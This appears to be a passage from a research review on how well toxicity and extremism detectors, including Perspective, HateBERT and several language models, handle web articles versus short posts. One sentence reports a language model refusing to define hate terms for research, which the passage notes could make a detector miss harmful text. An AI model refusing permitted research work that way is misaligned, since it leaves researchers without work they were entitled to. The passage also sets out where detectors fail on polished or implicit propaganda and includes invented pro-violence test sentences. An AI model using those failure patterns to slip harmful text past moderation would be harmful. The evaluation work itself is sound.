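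The labels cover five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation and radicalisation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-harm. A page is "safe" if it has nothing to do with these subjects, "topical" if it discusses one of them without promoting harm, and "toxic" if it promotes harm. For example, a history of riots is topical and an endorsement of terrorism is toxic. The topical pages are somewhat like matched negatives, because they share a subject with the toxic ones, though not necessarily a register.

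To test Perspective on these pages, Mendu and colleagues split each page into 500-character chunks to stay under the 501-character limit. They took the highest chunk score as the page's score and used a threshold of 0.4. They also tested Perspective on a public OpenAI moderation dataset of 1,680 short texts, 522 of them toxic.

| Detector | Web pages: precision | Web pages: recall | Web pages: F1 | Short texts: precision | Short texts: recall | Short texts: F1 |
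|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's moderation model) | – | – | – | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 Omni with a detailed prompt | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Perspective caught about half of the toxic texts in both tests. If length were the main reason for its misses, its recall should have been much higher on the short texts. The precision figures are also roughly comparable, because toxic texts made up 31% of the short set and at most 34% of the web pages.

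Perspective could still be weaker on long or formal prose despite the similar recall. Because each text received the score of its highest-scoring chunk, Perspective had ten chances to flag a page of 5,000 characters but only one or a few to flag a short text. It may have missed individual harmful passages more often on web pages and made up for this with the additional chances. Mendu and colleagues do not report results by passage or by register, which would show whether this happened.

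Much of the low recall probably comes from a mismatch between what Perspective measures and what this test labels toxic. The toxic pages include instructions for buying illegal drugs, health disinformation and advice that encourages eating disorders, all of which can be polite. Under Jigsaw's definition, a low score for such a page is correct, but this test counts it as a miss. Mendu and colleagues also attribute the low scores to the kinds of harm that Perspective covers. A similar mismatch can worsen results on short texts. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 for political incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold.

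### HateBERT before and after fine-tuning

Mendu and colleagues also trained their own detectors. They used GPT-4 Omni with the detailed prompt to label three million web pages, then trained several models on about 250,000 of them and tested the models on about 14,000 others. One of the models was HateBERT, a version of BERT specialised in abusive language. Before fine-tuning, it had a recall of 29% and an F1 of 0.39, and fine-tuning raised its F1 to 0.81.

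This gain of 42 points may not be due only to the web prose in the training data, because fine-tuning also introduced kinds of harm that HateBERT was never meant to detect. Suppose the five kinds of harm were equally common in the test set and did not overlap. A perfect hate-speech detector would then flag one-fifth of the toxic pages, for a recall of 20% and an F1 of 0.33. HateBERT's 0.39 is therefore little evidence that it failed because the texts were web pages. To isolate the effect of the new domain, one would have to compare its scores on hateful pages alone before and after fine-tuning, and Mendu and colleagues don't report those.

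In a cleaner test of the effect of length, Longformer, an encoder for long texts, had an F1 of 0.83 when it processed the first 512 tokens of a page and 0.85 when it processed 1,024, with the same training data. But 1,024 tokens is only about a quarter of a 3,000-word article, so the experiment gives little indication of how much a detector would gain from processing a whole one.

The 1,024-token version became the final detector, HarmFormer, which was trained on a quarter of a million web pages. Its F1 was 0.91 for sexual content and 0.61 for ideological harm. It was weakest on hate and violence, the category closest to extremist propaganda, where its F1 was 0.51 and it caught 44% of the toxic pages. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4 Omni rather than with people, because GPT-4 Omni labelled both the training and test pages using the same prompt. Against the experts' labels, GPT-4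 Omni had an F1 of only 0.67 on hate and violence.

### Pages that report on hate

Mendu and colleagues found that most of HarmFormer's false positives were "reporting" pages, which describe a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it, but they don't give a count. GPT-4 Omni often made the same mistake when it labelled pages, so HarmFormer probably learned it partly from its training data.

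When a news report quotes a racist speech, sometimes the only signs that the writer does not endorse it are a phrase such as "he told the crowd" or a paragraph of criticism further down. Cutting the page into chunks can remove these signs, since a 500-character chunk may consist entirely of the quotation.

Topical pages, such as news reports about hate and violence, are also far more common than toxic ones. In FineWeb, a filtered web crawl, GPT-4 Omni labelled 3.5% of pages as topical for hate and violence and 0.3% as toxic. In a sample of 10,000 pages, a detector that caught 60% of the toxic pages and wrongly flagged 5% of the topical ones would flag 18 of the 30 toxic pages and about 18 of the 350 topical ones. About half of its flags would be wrong even if it never flagged an unrelated page. The expert-labelled set has 59 topical pages and 43 toxic ones for hate and violence, so precision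 measured on it is higher than it would be on the open web.

### Moving a prompt to another language model

A developer can write the distinction between promoting harm and reporting on it into a language model's prompt. Some newer moderation models, including Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, also take the definition of harm from a prompt.

GPT-4 Omni achieved an F1 of 0.83 on the expert-labelled pages, apparently much better than Perspective, but this figure is probably too high. Mendu and colleagues repeatedly revised the prompt to improve its results on these pages. GPT-4 Omni had also preselected most of the candidates, so a harmful page it overlooked at that stage could not count as a miss later. Its results were also weaker in the categories that matter most here. It caught 61% of the toxic pages with hate and violence and 57% of those with ideological harm, compared with 87% of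 those with sexual content.

Mendu and colleagues then gave the same prompt to three other models.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Omni | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek R1 (a 32B version) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Most of the loss is in recall. Of the pages Gemma 2 flagged, 71% were toxic, but it missed more than three-quarters of the toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues expected a drop because they had tuned the prompt for GPT-4 Omni. But the models also differ in ability, and a fair comparison would tune a prompt for each. R1's recall of 3% is so low that it may have had trouble with the instructions or the answer format, though Mendu and colleagues don't discuss this.

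All four models are old, and current ones might lose less. A developer who replaces the model behind a prompt should still retest the detector. Users of a hosted service may not know when to retest. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always refers to the latest version, so the model can change without any change in the user's program.

In *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research*, more detailed prompts generally improved the classification of social-media posts, but overly complex ones could make it worse. GPT-3.5 was better at classifying far-left posts and GPT-4 at classifying far-right ones.

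### Four models and three definitions of extremism

In August 2026, Nikolaev and Mattheis had four newer models screen the 200,000 Dolma documents specifically for extremism. Three prompts each used one definition: the British government's, the one based on hostility to an out-group, and one that lists traits of extremists, such as intolerance and a preference for violence over persuasion. A fourth prompt gave all three definitions and asked whether the document met any of them. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then rechecked every flagged document using all three definitions. The table shows how many documents each model flagged and, in brackets, how many of those GPT-4o mini confirmed.

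| Model | Hostility to an out-group | List of traits | British government | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

The last column provides a check on consistency that needs no human labels. Any document that meets one definition also meets "any of the three", so a consistent model should flag at least as many documents with the combined prompt as with each separate one. Llama flagged fewer with the combined prompt than with the out-group definition alone. Gemma passed this test, but with the combined prompt it missed 69 of the 301 documents it had flagged with the out-group definition. Qwen 3.5 was more consistent, and again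 flagged between 85% and 93% of the documents it had flagged with the separate prompts.

The two newer models flagged fewer documents than the older ones, and GPT-4o mini confirmed a larger share of their flags. Under the British definition, for example, it confirmed 77% of Gemma's flags but only 38% of Llama's. Agreement between language models is weak evidence that a flag is correct, since both may confuse a text's subject with its purpose.

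Mattheis's close reading of 30 confirmed documents suggests that this happened fairly often. The documents included 10 extremist texts, 6 examples of hate speech, 4 news articles, and 4 highly partisan or violent texts without extremist narratives. Another 4 concerned local politics outside Europe and North America, and Mattheis could not judge them without more context. One text tried to make extreme ideas seem normal, and one was harmless.

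A third of the sampled texts were extremist, but the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 51%. Counting hate speech as well raises the share in the sample to about half. Under the British definition, 5 of the 10 texts were extremist, compared with 3 under the list of traits and 2 under the out-group definition, which also returned 4 texts with hate speech but no extremist narrative. With ten texts per definition, these differences could be due to chance, and no second reader checked the labels.

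The 30 texts range from a single paragraph to about four pages, and some are discussion threads merged into one document. The harmful texts often came from comments on message boards and other sites. At least one of the extremist texts is a more formal opinion column in which the writer announces a new book. Gemma can therefore detect some extremist content in polished prose, but nobody has measured how often.

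None of the 30 texts contained jihadist propaganda, and just one news story concerned jihadist terrorism. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms remove such material more strictly because governments have listed many jihadist groups as terrorist organisations. Jihadist propaganda may also be rare on the sites Dolma's text comes from. Either way, their results are very weak evidence of how well these models would detect an article from *Dabiq* or *Rumiyah*.

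### Why recall is unknown

Nikolaev and Mattheis could not count the extremist documents that the models missed. Gemma alone rejected more than 199,000 documents, too many to read, and a modest random sample would not have helped much. If Gemma missed 100 extremist documents, someone who read 1,000 random rejected documents would have a 61% chance of finding none.

If a sample of 1,000 rejected documents contained no harmful ones, the missed share could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 600 documents. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that the models found roughly 100 documents with extremist narratives or hate speech, or one in 2,000. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 14% to 100%. To show that recall was at least 50%, a reader would have to check about 6,000 rejected documents and find no harmful ones.

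With the combined prompt, GPT-4o mini confirmed 280 of Llama's documents and 217 of Gemma's, so Gemma rejected at least 63 documents that GPT-4o mini accepted. But if only a third of the confirmed documents are really extremist, many of these 63 rejections may have been correct.

Researchers could estimate recall better by adding known extremist documents to the collection and counting how many the model flags. They could do this with magazine articles and compare the result with recall on posts that promote the same group.

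### In-group language

A language model may also miss extremist content because it doesn't recognise the vocabulary. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with words from Stormfront and from Incels, a misogynist forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. For each forum, seven language models judged whether each of 3,050 words belonged to the group's own language. An expert on the group had labelled the words.

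Llama 3.3 did best on both forums, with an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. The gap exaggerates the difference between the forums, because 46% of the Incels words were in-group language but only 13% of the Stormfront words were. Labeling every word as in-group language would score 63% on Incels and 23% on Stormfront. The Incels words were also easier to spot because many share elements such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the best score for Incels was 71.0%.

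Llama 3.3 explained in-group terms much better when the prompt included posts that used them. It correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms without example posts and 90.3% with ten posts per term. For Stormfront, the share rose to 73.5% with ten posts. Long texts may help in the same way, since a magazine article may use a term many times and give enough context to reveal its meaning. The experiment doesn't test this, because all the examples came from short forum posts.

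In a few cases the model refused to define a term because it contained hate speech, mostly when the prompt didn't explain the purpose of the research. A similar refusal could cause a detector to miss harmful text if the detector treated every answer other than "yes" as "no".

De Kock and colleagues also warn that removing toxic text from training data can make language models worse at recognising it. Longpre and colleagues found evidence to support this when they trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered data, then fine-tuned them to identify toxic text. The models trained on heavily filtered data did worst, and the model trained on data without the least toxic documents did best. Filtering web pages with a comment detector may therefore make language models worse at detecting toxic text when they later replace that detector.

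To see whether more exposure helps, de Kock and colleagues continued training an encoder on about 18 million unlabelled posts from the two forums. They then fine-tuned it on labelled online content, mostly jihadist and far-right, to classify how radical a text was. Macro-F1 rose from 56.4 to 60.0. Continued training on Incels posts alone raised it to 59.6, even though that forum's ideology is quite different. De Kock and colleagues suggest that the encoder learned features common to radical communities. But it may instead have become better at processing informal forum language, so the gain might not carry over to magazine prose. A comparison with an encoder trained on harmless forum posts would help separate the two explanations.

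## Tests that change one feature of a text at a time

Tweets and magazine articles differ in many ways at once. To isolate one cause of a detector's scores, researchers can write two texts that differ in a single respect and compare their scores. If a detector gives "I'm a Methodist from Leeds" a score of 0.1 and "I'm a Muslim from Leeds" a score of 0.6, replacing "Methodist" with "Muslim" must have raised the score.

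Controlled tests are better for explaining a detector's errors than for predicting how many it will make. They use invented or edited texts, so the results don't show how often such texts occur or what share of real propaganda the detector would catch.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of 29 functional tests for hate-speech detectors. A functional test, an idea from software engineering, checks one specific ability, such as telling hateful swearing from harmless swearing. The researchers drew up 59 candidate tests from earlier studies and from interviews with 21 people who worked on online hate at British, German and American organisations. They kept those for which they could write sentences with a clear label. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants"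 to match "I hate immigrants".

Most of the sentences come from templates with a gap for a group's name, which the researchers filled with each of seven groups in turn. Five trained annotators then checked each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences.

The table gives the share of sentences that each of four detectors labelled correctly. The detectors are a BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets, another trained on the Founta tweets, Perspective's score for attacks on identity, and a commercial service called SiftNinja.

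| Kind of sentence | Correct label | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | hateful | 87% | 76% | 100% | 5% |
| Implicit insult to a group | hateful | 71% | 61% | 85% | 0% |
| Swearing that attacks nobody | harmless | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Neutral mention of a group | harmless | 21% | 59% | 84% | 100% |
| Negated hate ("We shouldn't let immigrants suffer") | harmless | 13% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
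| Criticism that quotes hate | harmless | 27% | 33% | 16% | 80% |
| Criticism that refers to hate without quoting it | harmless | 29% | 30% | 18% | 79% |

Perspective and the two BERTs handled swearing well, so they weren't just reacting to rude words. But they usually flagged sentences containing a hateful phrase even when the surrounding words reversed its meaning. SiftNinja's high scores on harmless sentences mean little because it caught only 9% of the hateful ones. Both BERTs had a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on held-out tweets, but that score doesn't show which sentences they would get wrong.

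Quoted hate remained a problem for later models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck results for three language models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. All three did worst on criticism that quotes hate, where Llama-3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%.

Current models do much better. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran HateCheck on four language models in September 2026. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful sentences flagged and the share of harmless sentences cleared, was between 0.95 and 0.97. But MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to criticise it. Its explanations mention the quotation but still treat the derogatory phrase as hateful. HateCheck has been public for years, so its sentences may be in newer models' training data,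 which would make their scores too high.

These results provide little evidence about magazine prose, because HateCheck sentences average nine words. None of them tests whether a detector can connect a quotation with a rebuttal several paragraphs later. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good result rules out a particular weakness but doesn't show that a detector is strong in general.

### Names of groups

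The poor results on neutral mentions have a well-studied cause. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, investigated why an early toxicity classifier from Jigsaw gave high scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". In its training data of 127,820 Wikipedia discussion comments, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training set had the same share, the proportion of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

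0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

Treating the word as a sign of toxicity was therefore an effective shortcut on these comments.

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues inserted identity terms into the same set of phrases, producing 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms, which reduced differences in the false-positive rate between terms by 29%. Adding 4,620 random article passages instead increased the differences by 5%, so the improvement came from the choice of terms and not from the extra data. With the targeted passages, ROC AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, falling from 0.960 to 0.959.

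This remedy could make a classifier worse at judging magazine articles. All the added passages are edited prose, and nearly all are harmless, so a classifier could learn that an encyclopedic style is a sign of harmless text. It would then give lower scores to well-edited propaganda. Dixon and colleagues were building a classifier for comments and did not test this. They matched the new passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tended to be short and their classifier was sensitive to length.

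Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in commercial detectors. In *Lost in Moderation*, they sent five million queries to five moderation services and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too much counter-speech and too much harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, while missing implicit hate.

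The clearest remaining effect of group names in the newest models is that they miss hate against some groups more often than others. Wang and Song used the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven groups. For each hateful template, they compared a model's error on the sentence about one group with its average error on the same sentence about the other six. Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. The gap was 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and too small to distinguish from zero for MiniMax. Röttger and colleagues found a much larger gap in the BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets, which labelled 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups.

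The models' explanations suggest a reason, though they may not reflect how a model reached its answer. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, its explanation described the sentence as personal dislike or said that it didn't target a group, although the model identified an attack on a group when the same sentence named a different one. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt reduced Hy4's gap only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and adding it raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

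Wang and Song also show that an uncontrolled comparison can mislead. GLM flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the templates were the same for every group, the excess was only 3.6 points. Most of the false alarms came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for some groups but not for others.

### Dialect

A harmless way of writing can also raise a score, even when the text mentions no group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines African American English, a dialect common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. In one example, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although the sentences have the same meaning and speakers of the dialect don't consider the second one toxic.

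For a larger comparison, Sap and colleagues used a program that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words. They trained one classifier on the Davidson tweets and another on the Founta tweets.

| Training data | False alarm measured | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson tweets | Non-offensive tweets labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta tweets | Non-abusive tweets labelled abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

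Overall accuracy hides this difference. The Davidson classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%). With so few errors, no more than about 12% of the tweets in African American English can have had a label other than "offensive", so the 46.3% rate was calculated from a small minority of them.

Unlike the Perspective example, this comparison uses different tweets for each dialect, so topics may differ too. The labels are also part of the problem. Sap and colleagues had people rate 1,351 tweets from 0 to 1 on whether anyone might find them offensive. Some raters saw only the text, while others also saw the likely dialect or were asked to consider the author's likely race. Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 when raters saw only the text and 0.44 in each of the other two groups. Three-quarters of the raters were White, and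 some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

More recent tests have also found bias against the dialect. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, gave text in African American English average scores 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate" as text in standard American English. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used paired texts in the two dialects to test reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American English. Reward models aren't harm detectors, but changing the dialect while keeping the meaning the same is a design that would also suit a test of register.

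The studies of dialect show informal language raising scores, but none of them tested whether formal prose gets scores that are too low.

### Explicit and implicit hate

Explicit hate speech uses slurs and open insults, while implicit hate speech conveys the same hostility through sarcasm, stereotypes or coded language. Both kinds can appear in any register, from tweets to pamphlets. But implicit hate speech is probably closer to polite propaganda, and researchers have tested how well classifiers transfer between the explicit and implicit kinds.

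Zhao and colleagues built their detector, CADET, on the causal graph described earlier, in which a text's label depends on the writer's motive and the setting but not on the style. An encoder turns a post into numbers, which CADET splits into separate parts for motive, target, style and context. Only the motive part, adjusted for context, feeds the final prediction. During training, the system flips the style part from explicit to implicit or back, leaves the other parts unchanged, and penalises any change in the prediction. This controlled edit changes the model's internal numbers instead of the text.

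The table compares CADET with an ordinary BERT on two datasets, IsHate and the Implicit Hate Corpus. Each detector was trained on one style and tested on the other.

| Collection and detector | Explicit to implicit: precision | Explicit to implicit: recall | Implicit to explicit: precision | Implicit to explicit: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate, BERT | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| IsHate, CADET | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
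| Implicit Hate Corpus, BERT | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, CADET | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

After training on explicit hate, BERT caught nearly all the implicit hate in IsHate, which a detector that relies on slurs should miss. On a third collection, AbuseEval, its recall was 1.00 and its precision 0.14, so it probably flagged almost everything. The cause could be class balance or the threshold, but Zhao and colleagues don't report AUC, which would help to identify it.

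Another reason for caution is that ShieldGemma has identical scores in both directions on three of the four collections, although the test texts should be different. In one experiment, removing the style-flipping penalty lowered CADET's F1 from 0.99 to 0.75, but a version that also lacked six other training objectives scored 0.89. CADET may well transfer better than BERT, but it's hard to say which part of its design is responsible.

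Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets in an implicit style, and kept 375 after checking the meaning by hand. CADET, trained only on explicit hate, reached a macro-F1 of 0.76 on the rewrites, compared with 0.68 for the next-best detector and 0.56 for HateBERT.

This is close to the kind of test we need for register, but it lacks two comparisons. The researchers produced harmless rewrites as a check but left them out of the scores, so we can't tell how readily each detector would flag any text rewritten by GPT-4. They also didn't include rewrites that kept the explicit style. Without those, we can't separate the effect of implicit wording from the effect of GPT-4's writing habits.

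### Hate that requires background knowledge

Some implicit hate is hard to detect because a reader needs to know something that isn't in the text. In *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) labelled about 10,000 sentences from Stormfront. Their classifiers missed one saying that "hoax of the 20th century" is probably available free online. It contains no insult and names no group, so only someone who recognises the phrase as Holocaust denial can see why the annotators labelled it hateful. Another refers to its target only as "themselves", so a reader needs the earlier posts to identify the group.

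The classifiers also wrongly flagged a sentence that insulted one individual and mentioned Hungarians and Tartars without attacking either group. De Gibert and colleagues don't count how often each kind of error occurred, but they did record that annotators asked to see more of the conversation for 22.7% of the hateful sentences and 8.0% of the others. The best classifier's accuracy was 78% without the sentences that prompted these requests and 73% with them. Another 168 sentences were hateful only in combination with their neighbours.

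The annotators needed less context as they read more of the forum, presumably because they had learned its slang and recurring ideas. Magazine writers may likewise assume that their readers know a prophecy or a doctrine, and the posts used to train a detector may mention neither.

### Familiar phrases in new combinations

A detector can also fail on a text whose parts are all familiar. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* using PLEAD, a collection of posts in which annotators marked phrases as, for example, a target or a threat. In real posts, certain insults and threats tend to go with certain groups, so the researchers used language models to write about 364,000 artificial posts in which each type of phrase appears equally often with every target and every label.

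They then trained Gemma-2-9B to mark threats. The scores are F1.

| Trained on | Tested on real posts | Tested on balanced posts |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| Balanced posts | 73.0 | 76.1 |

The model trained on the balanced posts scored 76.1 on them, so they aren't harder in themselves. The model trained on real posts missed threats it had learned to recognize in other contexts. For example, it marked "should be shot" as a threat directly after an insult but missed it in a sentence that began "I'm curious to read that some people believe".

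Calabrese and colleagues also built a harder test with combinations that did not occur in the balanced training set, including some new phrases and targets. Models had to sort whole posts into categories such as threats, dehumanising comparisons and harmless text. The best model, trained mostly on balanced posts, scored 50.3. Models trained only on real posts scored 46 to 47, compared with above 75 on ordinary PLEAD posts. Some of that drop comes from wrong labels, because an expert who checked 800 of the new posts found that only 76% had the right category.

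A detector may have the same difficulty with extremist magazine prose. If it has seen calls to violence only in slangy posts, and formal prose only in harmless articles, then a formal call to violence combines familiar features in a way it hasn't seen. Calabrese and colleagues varied targets and phrases but not register, so we can't tell from their scores how much worse a detector would perform.

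### A paired-register test

None of these experiments presents the same claim as both a post and a paragraph of an article. Such a test would need four texts for each claim, a harmful and a harmless version in each register, to check whether the detector still separates harmful from harmless. Here is an example set about the Guard, a fictional armed group that attacks civilians.

| | Post | Article paragraph |
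|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "the Guard is fighting for all of us. stop watching and go join them" | "The Guard is fighting on behalf of us all. Those who have so far only watched its campaign now have a duty to join it." |
| Harmless | "the Guard says it's fighting for all of us and we should go join them. it isn't, so don't" | "The Guard claims to be fighting on behalf of us all and calls on those who have only watched its campaign to join it. Nobody should believe the claim or answer the call." |

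The main result is the change in score within each pair. Suppose the harmful text scores 0.80 as a post and 0.45 as an article paragraph, and the harmless text scores 0.40 and 0.35. The harmful text's score falls by 0.35 and the harmless text's by only 0.05, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.10. If both scores had fallen by 0.35, the gap would be unchanged and a lower threshold for articles could fix the problem. Researchers would average these changes over many claims and count how many harmful texts fall below the threshold, since a large change in score may not change the decision.

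The comparison is fair only if the rewrite keeps the original meaning, which is difficult. Formal wording can lower the intensity, as when "go join them" becomes "membership deserves consideration". Replacing "them" with the name of an ethnic group changes the target. The rewrite may also be more explicit, because articles tend to spell out reasons that a post leaves unstated, or less explicit, if a direct order becomes a remark about duty. In each case, a different score could be correct because the content has changed.

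People therefore need to read both versions before the detector scores them. Ideally, each reader would see only one version of a claim and answer concrete questions about what the writer wants readers to do, whom the text attacks, how strongly it attacks them, and whether the writer endorses the message or reports it. Asking only how harmful the text seems would be risky, because readers may find polished prose less harmful for the same reason that Sap and colleagues' raters found one dialect more offensive. The researchers would then drop pairs whose answers differ too much and report how many they dropped. Zhao and colleagues kept fewer than four in ten of their rewrites, and the claims that pass such a check may be the easiest to rewrite.

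Even a faithful rewrite changes words that have nothing to do with register. Scoring a paraphrase in the same register shows how much these changes affect the result. For the harmful post above, the paraphrase could be "the Guard fights for every one of us. quit watching, go sign up". If this scores 0.75, rewording alone has lowered the score by 0.05, which leaves 0.30 of the 0.35 drop to attribute to the move to article prose. The same writer or language model should produce both the paraphrase and the article version, so that its habits affect both. It also makes sense to start some sets from article paragraphs and rewrite them as posts, in case originals and rewrites differ in ways that a detector can pick up.

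If the article version is much longer than the post, the test also needs a long post that makes the same claim, because a paraphrase similar in length to the original post doesn't control for length. Intensity is harder to control for because some of it may be inseparable from register. A post in capital letters with three exclamation marks conveys an urgency that edited prose can hardly reproduce. Researchers could write a calm and an urgent version of each post and compare their scores. If those scores differ as much as the scores for the post and the article, the detector may be responding to the loss of urgency rather than to the formal prose.

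## How to design a test across registers

Rewritten pairs isolate the effect of register, but a company that screens uploaded magazines also needs to know how often its detector is wrong about real articles. To find out, it has to choose a set of posts and magazine articles, which is the difficult part, then have people label them and compare the detector's errors on the two.

The company should settle its definition, its rules for choosing texts and its main comparison before running the detector. Otherwise someone may be tempted to drop inconvenient texts afterwards. *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* (Ikram and Haig, 2026) gives such a plan for comparing sentiment about economic policy on Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and Quora. Before counting any comments, Ikram and Haig chose fifteen events, such as the British mini-budget of September 2022, and set a minimum number of comments for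 each event on each platform.

### Defining the construct

Extremism is a construct, which means we can't observe it as directly as the length of a text. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into numbers. A detector's score is one operationalisation of extremism, and an annotator's label is another. Construct validity is the extent to which such measurements capture the construct and are useful for their purpose.

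One of their examples is a model that American healthcare providers used to find patients with the greatest care needs. It predicted future costs instead of needs. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs than white patients with the same needs. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. Labelling every text from *Dabiq* extremist and every text from CNN harmless is a similar shortcut, because it uses the publisher as a proxy for the content.

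Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, two of which matter most for register. Content validity means the measurement covers the whole construct, so a detector that catches only threats lacks it if the definition includes calm arguments for joining a violent group. Discriminant validity means the measurement doesn't pick up other constructs, so a detector lacks it if its scores rise whenever a text mentions Islam or uses slang. Validity is a matter of degree, so one good result can't establish it.

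They also ask for reliability, meaning similar inputs give similar outputs. To check this, a company can run the detector twice on the same articles, then again after trivial changes such as new line breaks. This matters most for language models, whose answers can vary between runs.

The definition of harmful content has to make sense in both registers. One possibility is "endorses violence against civilians, or urges readers to support a group that practises it". Annotators can apply this to a tweet or a six-page article, and it doesn't mention insults, tone or length. De Kock and colleagues use a broader definition, counting as radical any text that expresses a radical perspective in opposition to a political, social or religious system. That could include an essay by a pacifist anarchist.

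A scale is often more useful than a yes-or-no label. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024) uses one that runs from no radicalisation to calls for violent action, with levels such as expressing radical views and dehumanising outsiders in between. One level covers content that "uses or shares established extremist propaganda", including videos and slogans. If applied carelessly, this level would flag a journalist who posts a magazine cover, so the company should add a rule that quoting or sharing counts only if the writer endorses the message.

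### Labelling posts and articles

At least two trained readers should label each text independently, after practising on examples from both registers. For articles, they should label the whole text and also mark the passages that led to their decision. With both kinds of label, the company can tell whether the detector misses harmful passages or flags them but still clears the article when it combines the scores.

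Annotators shouldn't see the detector's score before they label a text. In the dissertation behind Ikram and Haig's plan, Ikram labelled 200 posts while reviewing the labels that VADER, a sentiment lexicon, had given them, so the reported agreement of about 0.78 (Cohen's kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance) is between one person and the lexicon. In the new plan, annotators label 1,000 to 1,500 comments without seeing any machine label, and a second annotator labels a quarter to a third of them.

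The company should report readers' agreement separately for posts and articles. Suppose readers agree on 95% of the posts and 75% of the articles. In a test with equal numbers of each, the pooled figure of 85% would hide their disagreement on a quarter of the articles, and some of the detector's apparent errors on articles would be disputes about the label. It's better to settle disputed labels by discussion, keep a record, and report results with and without those articles, because dropping them would make the test too easy.

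Even when readers agree closely, they may all share a bias, such as judging polished prose to be less extremist than it is. Asking them the concrete questions suggested for rewritten pairs reduces this risk here too.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists who compare test results between groups, such as speakers of two languages, look for measurement invariance. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) gives the standard definition, which for a detector amounts to

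P(score | extremism, register) = P(score | extremism)

In words, once we know how extremist a text is, knowing its register doesn't help us predict its score. Under this condition, if extremism were either present or absent, recall and the false-positive rate would be the same for posts and articles at every threshold.

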